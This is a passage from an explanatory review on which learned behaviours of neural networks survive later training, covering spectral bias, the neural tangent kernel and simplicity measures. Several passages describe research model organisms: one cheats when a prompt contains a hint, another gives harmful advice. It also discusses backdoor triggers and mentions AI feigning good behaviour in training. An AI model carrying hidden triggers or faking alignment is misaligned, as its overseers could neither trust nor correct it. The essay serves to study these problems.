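# Predicting which learned model behaviours are hardest to train away

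## What it means to train a behaviour away, and the prediction to be tested

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A developer who finds that a finished model flatters its users or repeats a false belief will therefore usually try to fix it with more training. This removes some unwanted behaviours quickly but leaves others in place, and it would help to know in advance which ones will persist. One proposed prediction is based on the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. If simple patterns also last longer, a general trait such as a gloomy tone should be harder to train away than a behaviour tied to a special condition, such as being gloomy only when answering questions about Belgian law.

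### How training sets a network's weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of small connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number that engineers call a weight. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in an introductory review of the field, compare the weights to knobs that determine what output the machine gives for each input. Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. For every weight, the training algorithm works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The full list of these numbers is the gradient. The algorithm then moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction, and starts again with fresh examples:

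new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

LeCun and colleagues describe the loss as a hilly landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with each step heading down the steepest slope. In practice, each step estimates that direction from only a small batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Nothing in this procedure refers to behaviours. The algorithm changes weights to suit the current batch, and the same weights serve many behaviours at once, so a step can help or harm the model's performance on inputs that were nowhere in the batch. For small steps there is a simple approximation. Let g_new be the gradient for the later training task, and let g_old be the gradient of a loss that is low when the model shows some older behaviour. One step on the new task then changes the old loss by about

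− step size × (g_old · g_new)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive sum means that the new training strengthens the old behaviour without aiming at it, and a negative sum means that it weakens it. If the sum is zero the step leaves the old behaviour alone, at least to a first approximation.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

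Developers train a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, while gradient descent reduces its prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant.

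Post-training is meant to turn a language model into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to produce such answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the training rewards some and penalises others. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI did this for its early assistant InstructGPT. People ranked alternative answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI used that network's scores to update the language model. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the human rankings with an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

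This difference affects what later training can remove. A supervised example can put the model in any situation the developer thinks of, but reinforcement learning acts only on answers the model gives, so it never penalises a bad habit that doesn't appear in them.

The stages also use very different amounts of computation. Türkoğlu reports that pre-training GPT-3, the model underneath InstructGPT, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Post-training therefore used less than 2 percent as much computation as pre-training. The imbalance is probably smaller now, because those models are old and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training. Still, a habit from pre-training can have far more training behind it than anything a developer adds afterwards.

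### Dispositions and conditional behaviours

A disposition is a tendency that shows across most inputs, such as a style, a belief or a character trait. A conditional behaviour appears only when the input meets some condition. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a model with each kind to study their removal. The model with the conditional behaviour cheats on multiple-choice questions if the prompt contains a hint, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher gave the answer as E. Without a hint, it answers normally. The model with the disposition, which they fine-tuned on computer code with security holes, gives harmful replies to many kinds of open-ended messages. For example, it may respond to a user who mentions being bored with a suggestion involving expired medicines.

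A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone plants in a model on purpose, through the training data or by changing the weights. Its trigger is the input pattern that sets it off.

### Persistence and how to measure it

Persistence is how much of a behaviour remains after a stated amount and kind of later training. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test prompts rudely, and after fine-tuning on a thousand customer-service dialogues it answers 20 of them rudely. A quarter of the behaviour has persisted through that training. The definition includes the amount and kind of training because a different thousand examples might well have left more or less. The model also has to remain usable, since enough damage to the weights will remove any behaviour. He et al. therefore score general ability alongside the behaviour they want to suppress.

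The obvious test is whether the behaviour still appears. For the cheating model, He and colleagues take the questions it gets right without a hint and count how often the hint makes it switch to the planted wrong answer. For backdoors, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. These tests are easy to run and measure what users will encounter. But they can miss a behaviour whose trigger nobody tried, and they don't measure how close the behaviour is to returning.

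For that, researchers can retrain the model on the lost behaviour and time its return. The idea comes from the study of human memory, where a person who can no longer recall something may still learn it again faster than a beginner would. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applies this measure, "relearning savings", to facts in a language model:

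savings = gain from retraining a model that once knew the fact − gain from the same retraining in a model that never did

A positive result means that some effect of the earlier learning remains. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studies speech models that have switched from a first language to a second, much like children adopted abroad. It counts the steps of retraining they need to regain a set accuracy in the first language.

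The choice of comparison model matters a good deal. Zhou gives the comparison model the same names, possible answers and sentence formats, and withholds only the link between them, so that general familiarity is not mistaken for memory of the fact. Simple behaviours may also return quickly just because they are easy to learn, so raw relearning speed could make them look persistent even if later training had removed them completely.

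Researchers can also look for traces inside the model. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, study expressions that a pre-trained model treats as synonyms, some of which are missing from the fine-tuning data. They run a text through the model, swap one expression for a synonym missing from that data, run the text again, and compare the internal activity from which the model predicts the next token. If h and h′ are the two standardised lists of d activity values, the score is the average of (h · h′)/d over many texts. It stays near 1 as long as the model treats the two expressions alike. Similarly, a bilingual model fine-tuned only on English may write no French but still make use of a French sentence in its input.

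Traces may also lie in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* (2026) studies behaviours that researchers install by editing weights directly, and separates "behavioural preservation" from "mechanistic persistence", which is whether the edit itself remains intact. A surviving trace is weaker evidence than it may look, because a model can carry information that no longer affects its behaviour.

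"Trained away" can mean two things. Suppression stops a behaviour from showing but leaves the mechanism that produces it in the weights, while removal destroys that mechanism. The two look identical on an ordinary test of the model's outputs.

### Opposed and unrelated training

If an assistant praises every essay its users show it, its developer might fine-tune it on weak essays paired with frank comments. This is opposed training, because the examples evoke the behaviour and reward a different response. The developer might later fine-tune the same assistant to convert recipes from cups to grams. This is unrelated training, because nobody in the examples asks for an opinion, so the data neither evoke the flattery nor correct it.

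The boundary is less clear for broad traits. If the assistant also responds to recipes with a compliment, and the target answers contain only the conversion, then training on the recipe data also corrects its flattery. Hardly any training is wholly unrelated to a disposition that shows nearly everywhere. Real datasets also mix examples that oppose a behaviour with examples unrelated to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering*, about one training example in a thousand deliberately opposes one of the installed behaviours, on the reasoning that training with no bearing on a behaviour would not test its resilience.

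Unrelated training can still damage a trained behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, call the loss of a trained behaviour under later, harmless fine-tuning "wash-out". One reason to expect it is that the old and new training share weights, so the recipe data may happen to push those weights in a direction that hurts the older behaviour. Another is noise, which moves weights in random directions. Luo and colleagues point out that when every step is about the same size, steps in a constant direction move a weight a distance proportional to the number of steps, while steps in random directions move it a distance proportional only to the square root of that number. Ten thousand steps in one direction move a weight ten thousand step-lengths, while ten thousand random steps move it roughly a hundred. A behaviour should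 therefore last much longer under noise alone than under a steady push.

### The argument from simplicity

The case for expecting general traits to be the stubborn ones has three premises.

1. Networks learn simple functions first.
2. What a network learns first, or what fills more of the space of possible weights, is harder to disturb.
3. General dispositions are simpler than conditional behaviours.

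Therefore dispositions persist through later training and conditional behaviours fade.

A function here is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, and neural networks' tendency to prefer simple functions is called simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a trade-off in which a network learns a more complex feature only when the feature improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. The best-known form is spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, named in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019). This is the best-established part of the argument.

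The inference from how a behaviour is learned to how well it survives later training is less secure, and it combines two ideas. The first is about order. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, connect simplicity bias to forgetting and propose that image classifiers forget last what they learned first. The second is about how many of the possible weight settings produce a behaviour. A gloomy model's weights lie in a region of settings that all make the model gloomy, and later training moves them. The larger the region, the less likely a move of a given length is to leave it, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes complex functions as having an exponentially smaller share of the possible settings than simple ones.

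A large region can still be easy to leave, because it may be narrow around the point where training stopped. The argument from size also suits a random walk much better than directed movement. Training against a behaviour moves the model toward the nearest edge of the region, so the region's total size does little to preserve the behaviour.

The intuition behind the third premise is that a model which is always gloomy needs one manner, while a model which is gloomy only about Belgian law must recognise the topic, keep two manners and switch between them. That seems right when the manner is the same in both cases, but it is much less clear when the behaviours differ in content. For example, printing a fixed phrase after a code word is a conditional behaviour with a very short rule, whereas an even-handed political outlook is a disposition that would take pages to describe. Whether the premise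 holds depends heavily on what "simple" means, and Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, complains that discussions of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training often leave the word vague.

### Rival predictors

Three properties other than simplicity might predict which behaviours survive later training. The first is exposure, the degree to which the later training data evokes the behaviour. If exposure is the right predictor, a behaviour survives when nothing in the new data evokes it. The second is gradient alignment, the sign of the sum g_old · g_new, which predicts survival wherever the new task pushes the shared weights in the same direction as the old behaviour does. The third is the amount of earlier training, which predicts that a behaviour trained on many examples will outlast one trained on few.

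Forecasts based on exposure and simplicity can conflict. Suppose a developer puts two rude models through ordinary politeness training. One is rude to everybody, and the other only to users who type a certain code word. The first model is rude in batch after batch, and training corrects it each time. The code word never comes up, so training puts no direct pressure on the rudeness it triggers. Based on exposure, we would expect the code-word rudeness to be more likely to survive. Based on simplicity, we would expect the opposite, because being rude to everybody is the simpler behaviour.

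The fairest test of whether simplicity makes a behaviour last longer would be to train models equally on a disposition and a conditional behaviour, then give them later training that evokes neither. If the initial training were unequal, the disposition might outlast the conditional behaviour merely because it had more training examples.

### What depends on the answer

He and colleagues ask how a developer can suppress a behaviour once someone has noticed it, and whether the suppression will survive later training. Models usually get more training. Companies keep adding skills to them, and when they publish the weights, outsiders fine-tune the models for their own purposes.

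If the simplicity argument is right, ordinary training will slowly remove hidden conditional flaws, and developers should focus on broad bad traits. If exposure is the better guide, broad traits are easier to remove because they keep appearing where training can correct them, and the danger is behaviours whose triggers nobody has found. Finding the trigger also lets developers train against it directly. He et al. could write training examples that targeted the hint that made their model cheat, but they had no such target for the broadly harmful model and used general safety data instead.

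Developers also want good behaviour to persist. De la Fuente and Conmy note that a well-aligned model should stay aligned through further training, including more reinforcement learning. Whatever makes a bad disposition hard to train away should do the same for honesty, so a developer who accepted the simplicity argument would have reason to teach honesty as a general trait rather than as a list of rules for particular cases.

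## Why low frequencies are learned first, and what that implies for later training

The best evidence that networks learn simple functions first comes from experiments with waves, where "simple" can be defined exactly as low-frequency. A chart of a garden's hourly temperature over a year shows one long wave from winter to summer and back, with 365 small ripples on top, one for each day and night. The long wave has a low frequency, one cycle a year, and the ripples have a high one, one cycle a day. Fourier analysis can break almost any curve into sine waves like these, each with a frequency and an amplitude, which is its height.

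A network's output traces a curve as its input moves steadily in one direction. If the output changes slowly, the curve consists mostly of low frequencies. A model whose answers are equally gloomy on every topic gives a flat line, which has a frequency of zero. A model whose answers are gloomy only about Belgian law gives a flat line with a narrow spike, which takes many high-frequency waves to build. This is only a loose picture for text, because there is no obvious way to arrange all possible questions along a line.

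### Fitting a sum of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues built a curve by adding up ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained a network to reproduce the curve from its values at 200 evenly spaced points. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Every training step used all 200 points, so random batch selection could not affect the order in which the network learned the waves. Training ran for 80,000 steps, and every 100 steps the researchers measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. They averaged the results over ten runs.

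The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last when all ten waves had the same amplitude. It kept to this order in another version of the experiment, where the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. In that version, missing the fastest wave added a hundred times as much squared error as missing the slowest.

Networks can take much longer to learn high frequencies than low ones. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data, but the whole curve only after about 22,000. They also derived a rule that the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency, so a wave of frequency 50 takes about a hundred times as long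 as one of frequency 5. When they tested the rule on shallow networks and on deep ones with five and ten hidden layers, the measured exponents were between 1.94 and 2.15. The rule predicts only a twelvefold difference between frequencies 4 and 14, so the two-wave example is more extreme than usual.

### Why the fast waves come late

Rahaman and colleagues give two reasons why networks learn low frequencies first. To fit a high-frequency wave, a network's output has to change steeply, and the size of the network's weights limits how steep its output can be. Gradient descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns steep functions later. Consistent with this, each layer's spectral norm (the most that the layer can stretch its input) rose as the network learned higher frequencies.

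The other reason concerns the rate at which the error at each frequency shrinks. Take the error that remains at frequency k. The target is fixed, so this error changes only because the network's output changes, and the output changes only because the weights move:

rate of change of the error at k = sensitivity of component k to the weights × speed of the weights

All the waves share one set of weights, so the speed of the weights is the same for every frequency, but the sensitivity differs. Rahaman and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the sensitivity falls at least as fast as 1/k once k is large, and much faster in most directions of a many-dimensional input. Doubling the frequency therefore at least halves the maximum speed at which the network can correct the error. This is only an upper limit on the rate, but it implies the same order of learning as in the experiment.

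### Adding noise to the trained weights

The same researchers ran another experiment to see what happens to a wave after the network has learned it. They trained the network on waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies from 10 to 50, until it had fitted them. Then they moved the weights a set distance in a random direction and measured how much of each wave was left. They averaged over 100 random directions and repeated the test at different distances.

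The same disturbance removed far more of the high-frequency waves than of the low-frequency ones. This is the closest the theory of spectral bias comes to a result on persistence, and it suggests that simple functions persist better.

Rahaman and colleagues take this to mean that a fast wave needs many weights finely tuned to work together, so that a small shift in any of them spoils it. In support, they calculate that among all settings in which no weight exceeds some maximum size, the share by volume that produces a noticeable amount of any frequency above k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k². Their mathematics also allows a component's sensitivity to weight changes, relative to its own size, to grow in proportion to k, so a wave of frequency 50 could be up to five times as sensitive as an equally tall wave of frequency 10.

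Something similar happens in image classifiers. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) disturbed trained networks either by resetting a random part of the weights or by setting the smallest weights to zero and returning the rest to earlier values. Both methods did more harm to the classification of difficult or mislabelled images than to that of easy or correctly labelled ones, even though the networks had classified both groups perfectly beforehand. A mislabelled image is a good stand-in for a high frequency because the network's output has to change sharply at that image and change back for its neighbours.

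### What the theory predicts for opposed training

Unlike random noise, training against a behaviour has a target, and the theory of spectral bias leads to a very different answer in this case.

Let f be the list of a network's outputs on the training inputs, and y the list of outputs that the training rewards. If the loss is the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the outputs by about

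change in f = − η K (f − y)

where η is the step size. K is a table with one entry for each pair of training inputs, and the entry records how much a step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. Researchers call this table the neural tangent kernel. In general it changes as the weights move. A linearised network is one in which the weights move so little that K stays practically constant, which is a good approximation for very wide networks trained with small steps.

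With K constant, the error separates into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode has a number λ, its eigenvalue, and each step multiplies the error along mode i by 1 − ηλ_i. After t steps,

error along mode i ≈ starting error × exp(−η λ_i t)

In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) use this formula to explain spectral bias. In an ordinary network, slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast waves, so the error in the slow waves disappears first.

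They assume a network whose output starts near zero. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) gives the same equation for a network that starts from any function, so it also covers later training. If the starting function is the behaviour a model already has, and y is the behaviour a developer now wants, the gap between them closes at a rate that depends only on the step size and the eigenvalue. The rate is the same whether the network is acquiring a behaviour or losing one, so a behaviour that was quick to learn is also quick to reverse.

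Suppose a developer trains a model against two behaviours, using a step size η of 0.1. The simple behaviour has an eigenvalue λ of 1, and the complex one has an eigenvalue of 0.01. Cutting a gap to 5 percent of its original size takes ln(20)/(ηλ) steps, or about 3/(ηλ).

| | Simple behaviour (λ = 1) | Complex behaviour (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed in one step | 10% | 0.1% |
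| Steps until half the gap remains | about 7 | about 700 |
| Steps until 5% of the gap remains | about 30 | about 3,000 |

After 30 steps, the simple behaviour is almost gone, but 97 percent of the gap for the complex one remains. A developer who stopped training then would have removed the broad trait but kept the special case.

Training shrinks the gap between the old behaviour and the new one, so its difficulty depends on how simple the change is. Making a rude model polite to everybody is a simple change because it is the same for every user. Making it polite to everybody except users who type a certain code word is harder, even though the model starts from the same simple behaviour. The network would first become polite to everyone, including users who type the code word, and only slowly learn the exception.

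The theory therefore predicts that simple behaviours last longer than complex ones when the disturbance is unrelated to them, but disappear sooner when training opposes them. The second premise of the simplicity argument, that what a network learns first is harder to disturb, can hold only for disturbances that don't oppose the behaviour.

Even that half of the prediction has a weakness, because it doesn't follow from the decay formula. A mode with a large eigenvalue responds strongly to the weights, which makes it quick to train but should also make it easy to disturb. In a linearised network, random noise in the weights moves each mode by an amount proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so the simple behaviour in the table would move ten times as far as the complex one. Rahaman and colleagues observed the reverse for waves of equal amplitude. The most likely explanation is that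 a network trained long enough to fit fast waves is no longer close to linear, and that its fast waves have come to depend on delicate arrangements of weights. If so, the linear theory supports the claim that simple functions can be reversed quickly, but the claim that they withstand noise depends on the experiment and the volume calculation.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for a two-layer network without ReLU units, which learns the features of its task from largest to smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but once there is noise in the weights, it also raises the loss by at least cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the number of inputs. If c is 0.5, a feature of size 2 lowers the loss by 4 and raises it by at least 1, while a feature of size 0.5 lowers it by 0.25 and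 raises it by at least 0.25, which cancels the whole benefit. Features learned later therefore lose a larger share of their benefit to noise. In this model, though, the early features are protected by their size, and frequency plays no part.

How well the linear formula describes the fine-tuning of language models is partly unknown. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often follows it when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. Fine-tuning is a promising case for the formula because it usually moves the weights much less than pre-training does. But the result may not carry over to chatbots, which write long answers, or to reinforcement learning, which has no fixed list of target outputs. A review of the field, *Spectral methods* (2026), still describes the kernel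 account of spectral bias as an explanation for certain situations and some architectures.

### How fine-tuning differs from random noise

The noise experiment is useful for predicting persistence only if unrelated fine-tuning acts somewhat like noise. To compare the two, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small language models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models on material such as mathematics, code and question answering, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. For a fixed amount of noise or a fixed fine-tuning step size, this harm grew steadily with the length of pre-training.

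Noise thus predicts fairly well how fragile a model is as a whole, but it predicts less well which parts will break, because fine-tuning changes the weights more in some directions than in others, while random noise favours no direction. Each table of weights can be split into singular components, which are simple input-output patterns ranked by strength. *Least but not Last* (2026) fine-tuned one band of these components at a time and found that training either the strongest or the weakest band changed the very strongest pre-trained components more than training a middle band did.

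*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) reports that partly undoing fine-tuning can reduce forgetting. Researchers fine-tuned two language models of about 7 and 8 billion weights and an image generator, then restored the directions of some components to their pre-trained values and left the others as they were. Restoring the strongest components consistently reduced forgetting with every fine-tuning method tested. Much of the forgetting was therefore in the original model's strongest patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dominant, general patterns survive later training best. The two results don't refute the noise experiment, since a strong component of a weight table need not correspond to a low frequency in the model's behaviour. They do show that fine-tuning can disrupt a model's main structures, an effect that an isotropic disturbance (one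 equally likely to go in any direction) doesn't capture.

### When low frequencies do not come first

The tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones also depends on how the network is built. In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) prove that for any network trained by gradient descent, the speed of learning falls to zero as the frequency goes to infinity. This leaves open what happens among the frequencies that matter in practice. In one experiment, they fitted networks of different depths to eight points taken from a sum of two low-frequency waves. ReLU networks produced a smooth curve at every depth, while networks with sine or bell-shaped activation functions produced more irregular curves the deeper they were.

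The difference seems to lie in the state of the networks before training. The deep sine and bell-shaped networks started out full of high frequencies, while the ReLU networks started out smooth. Even a ReLU network did badly on new data when it started with more high frequencies. So complex content present at the start can survive training that fits every example, because eight points are too few to remove all the wiggles between them. Fine-tuning is similar in that the model starts with whatever it learned in pre-training.

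ReLU is not always the smoothest choice either. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use spectral bias to reconstruct functions in theoretical physics from very little data, relying on the network converging to the smooth solution. They had to use tanh and GELU, which are smoother activation functions, because ReLU gave rougher functions and worse results.

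The form of the input matters at least as much. Tancik and colleagues replaced a single input coordinate with a set of sines and cosines of that coordinate. Their network practically never learned the high frequencies without this step, but learned all of them with a suitable set. The encoding had raised the eigenvalues of the fast waves, and the decay formula predicted the change in speed fairly accurately. *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) therefore proposes the name "eigenvector bias", because the network first learns whatever has a large eigenvalue, which is usually the low frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) contains a counterexample in which the input features centre on a frequency other than zero, and the network learns the frequencies near that centre before the low ones.

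This could change the prediction substantially for a pre-trained language model, whose later layers represent a question by features that reflect its language, topic and tone. If one of the prominent features marks questions about law, a behaviour tied to legal questions may have a large eigenvalue even though its description includes a condition. The model would then learn the behaviour quickly, and opposed training would quickly reverse it.

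The arrangement of the data can have the same effect. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 points along a closed, flower-shaped curve and trained a network on waves running along it, with frequencies up to 200. On a plain circle, the network learned low frequencies first, as usual. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high-frequency waves. This is because a wave that peaks at the tip of each petal and dips between petals alternates rapidly along the curve, but in the plane it depends only on distance from the centre, which is a simple function to learn.

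Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, found a further influence on learning order that is independent of the labels. Networks learn fastest along the directions in which the input data vary most. In deep image classifiers, this effect was clearest early in training. When they removed it by evening out the variation across directions, different networks still learned the images in a consistent order, so something else must also affect the order.

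### Image classifiers and language models

Spectral bias occurs in image classifiers as well as in networks fitted to toy curves. Nobody can compute the full frequency content of a modern image classifier, because its input has thousands of dimensions. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) therefore added a wave of known frequency to the training labels and measured when the network began to reproduce it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks learned low-frequency waves almost at once but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data.

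The same researchers also tracked a network's output along straight lines between photographs. As training went on, the output became more variable between photographs of different classes, as the theory would suggest, but smoother between photographs of the same class. *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization and the Spectral Bias of DNNs* (2020) describes a related effect in networks trained with some false labels. High frequencies kept growing along the data, where the network had to fit the false labels, but the function flattened out away from the data. This left isolated exceptions in smooth surroundings, and a conditional behaviour has much the same shape. Continued training preserved the exceptions here because the false labels were still in the training data.

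Even the nature of the bias is less certain in language models. They learn early how common each word is, and then which words tend to follow which. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models develop during training, points out that this is simplicity in a statistical sense and has no necessary connection with waves. It suggests that networks may favour common patterns rather than simple ones, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The two explanations make different predictions for a complex behaviour with very many training examples. The order may also break down when the data change. According to *Natural Spectral Fusion* (2025), networks may learn slow and fast components in a mixed order in some settings where the training conditions shift over time, as they do between pre-training and fine-tuning.

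*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the noise experiment. Wang and Bagci randomly damaged eight language models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, in four ways: adding noise, setting weights to zero, silencing units and removing whole layers. They also compressed the models with three standard methods. Across 16 tasks with short answers, the four kinds of random damage destroyed abilities in nearly the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.90 between kinds.

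Complexity partly explained that order, as each extra number in an addition problem made the model's ability to solve it more fragile. But the best predictor that Wang and Bagci tested across tasks was the answer margin, which is how much higher the undamaged model scored the right answer than the highest-scoring wrong one. It explained about 63 percent of the differences between tasks in a typical model. The model lost facts with rare answers first. For capital cities, it tended to keep a fact longer if the country and its capital appeared together more often in a large body of training text, with a typical correlation of 0.42.

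Margin and repetition reflect the amount of training behind a behaviour more than its simplicity. The model retains "Paris is the capital of France" longer than the same statement about a country that few people write about, though it is no simpler. The order also did not carry over to longer tasks such as writing code or reasoning in several steps, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model followed it. Wang and Bagci damaged or compressed their models without fine-tuning them, so their results extend the noise experiment to large language models but do not test the prediction about opposed training.

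## When a behaviour counts as simple

The third premise of the simplicity argument is that general dispositions are simpler than conditional behaviours. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity that applies to both. For waves, "simple" means low-frequency, but most of a chatbot's habits don't resemble waves. Researchers can instead measure how long a behaviour's description is, how sensitive the behaviour is to small changes in the input, how large a weight change is needed to produce it, or how fast a network learns it. These measures often give similar rankings, but they rank a behaviour with a rare trigger very differently from one another.

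### Description length

The most general measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the function. No method can compute this for every function, so researchers estimate it with compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated stretches.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used such an estimate to study what untrained networks compute. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. Seven bits have 128 possible settings, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such strings. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

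If all functions were equally likely, practically none would have appeared twice. Instead, some turned up again and again, and the researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had short descriptions. This fits a general bound,

probability of f ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Each extra bit of description lowers the ceiling on the probability by the same factor. The result depends on how the weights are drawn, though. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the bias weakens in ten-layer networks with much larger random weights. Most draws then give complex functions, simply because there are so many of them.

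Let an output of 1 mean that the network acts. "Always act" is a string of 128 ones, which is as simple as a string can be. "Act if the first bit is 1" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and "act only if all seven bits are 1" gives 127 zeros followed by a single one. Both compress very well, so a rare trigger adds little complexity by this measure. The parity rule, "act if the number of 1s is odd", gives a string with no long runs and no block that occurs three times in a row, so the string compresses less well, even though the rule fits in a sentence. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other estimates, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. The estimates correlated but captured different regularities, and the researchers leave open which best suits real-world data.

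### Sensitivity and Fourier degree

The sensitivity of a function on a given input is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own. The average of this number over all inputs is called the average sensitivity, or total influence. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as the counterpart of a curve's smoothness for functions of bits.

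Functions of bits also have a Fourier analysis, with products in place of sine waves. Write each bit as +1 or −1. A product of k bits changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so k, the degree, plays the part of the frequency. Every function of bits is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way. When the function's outputs are also +1 and −1, the two measures are connected by a formula that *Further evidence towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture* (2026) uses as a starting point:

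total influence = sum over all products of (degree × weight²)

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, favour functions of low sensitivity, meaning that flipping a single input bit rarely changes the output. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, once the inputs are long enough, there are many inputs on which no single flip changes the output. Almost no setting of the weights can therefore compute a function that lacks such inputs at those lengths. Parity is one such function, because every flip changes its output, and "act if the first bit is 1" is another, because flipping the first bit always changes its output. The theorem is about very long inputs, and at moderate lengths the transformers they trained failed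 on parity but learned the first-bit rule reliably.

Two other papers suggest how this bias affects sensitive behaviours. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. This supports the idea that some complex behaviours are fragile. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers often miss the true rule when the input bits are noisy, because the rule that predicts best on noisy data tends to be less sensitive than the true one. A model that learns a trigger from noisy data may therefore also respond to inputs that nearly match it.

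### Weight change and learning speed

A behaviour can also count as simple if a small change to an existing model is enough to produce it. Researchers can measure the size of that change by how far the weights move, as some do when comparing broad with narrow misbehaviour, or by how many numbers it takes to specify the change.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to make that count as small as possible. They started with a language model of about 7 billion weights that solved 76 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 91 percent by adjusting only 13 numbers, each of which scaled a fixed pattern of changes across many weights. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83 percent, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.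 The size of the change thus depends on the training method as well as the behaviour. It also depends on the model, since this one could already solve most of the problems, and Morris and colleagues mention that models in its family may have been trained on similar ones in pre-training.

Learning speed is the fraction of training epochs (passes through the data) at which the model classifies an example correctly. If a network gets an image right from the third of ten epochs onwards, the image scores 0.8. Calculating this score requires no theory of complexity, so it is a convenient candidate for predicting forgetting. But a network may learn an example quickly because it has seen many similar ones, so the score reflects the amount of training as well as simplicity.

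Two functions of the same degree can take very different times to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four bits, z₁ to z₄, hidden among d bits in all:

A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

B = z₁z₂z₃z₄

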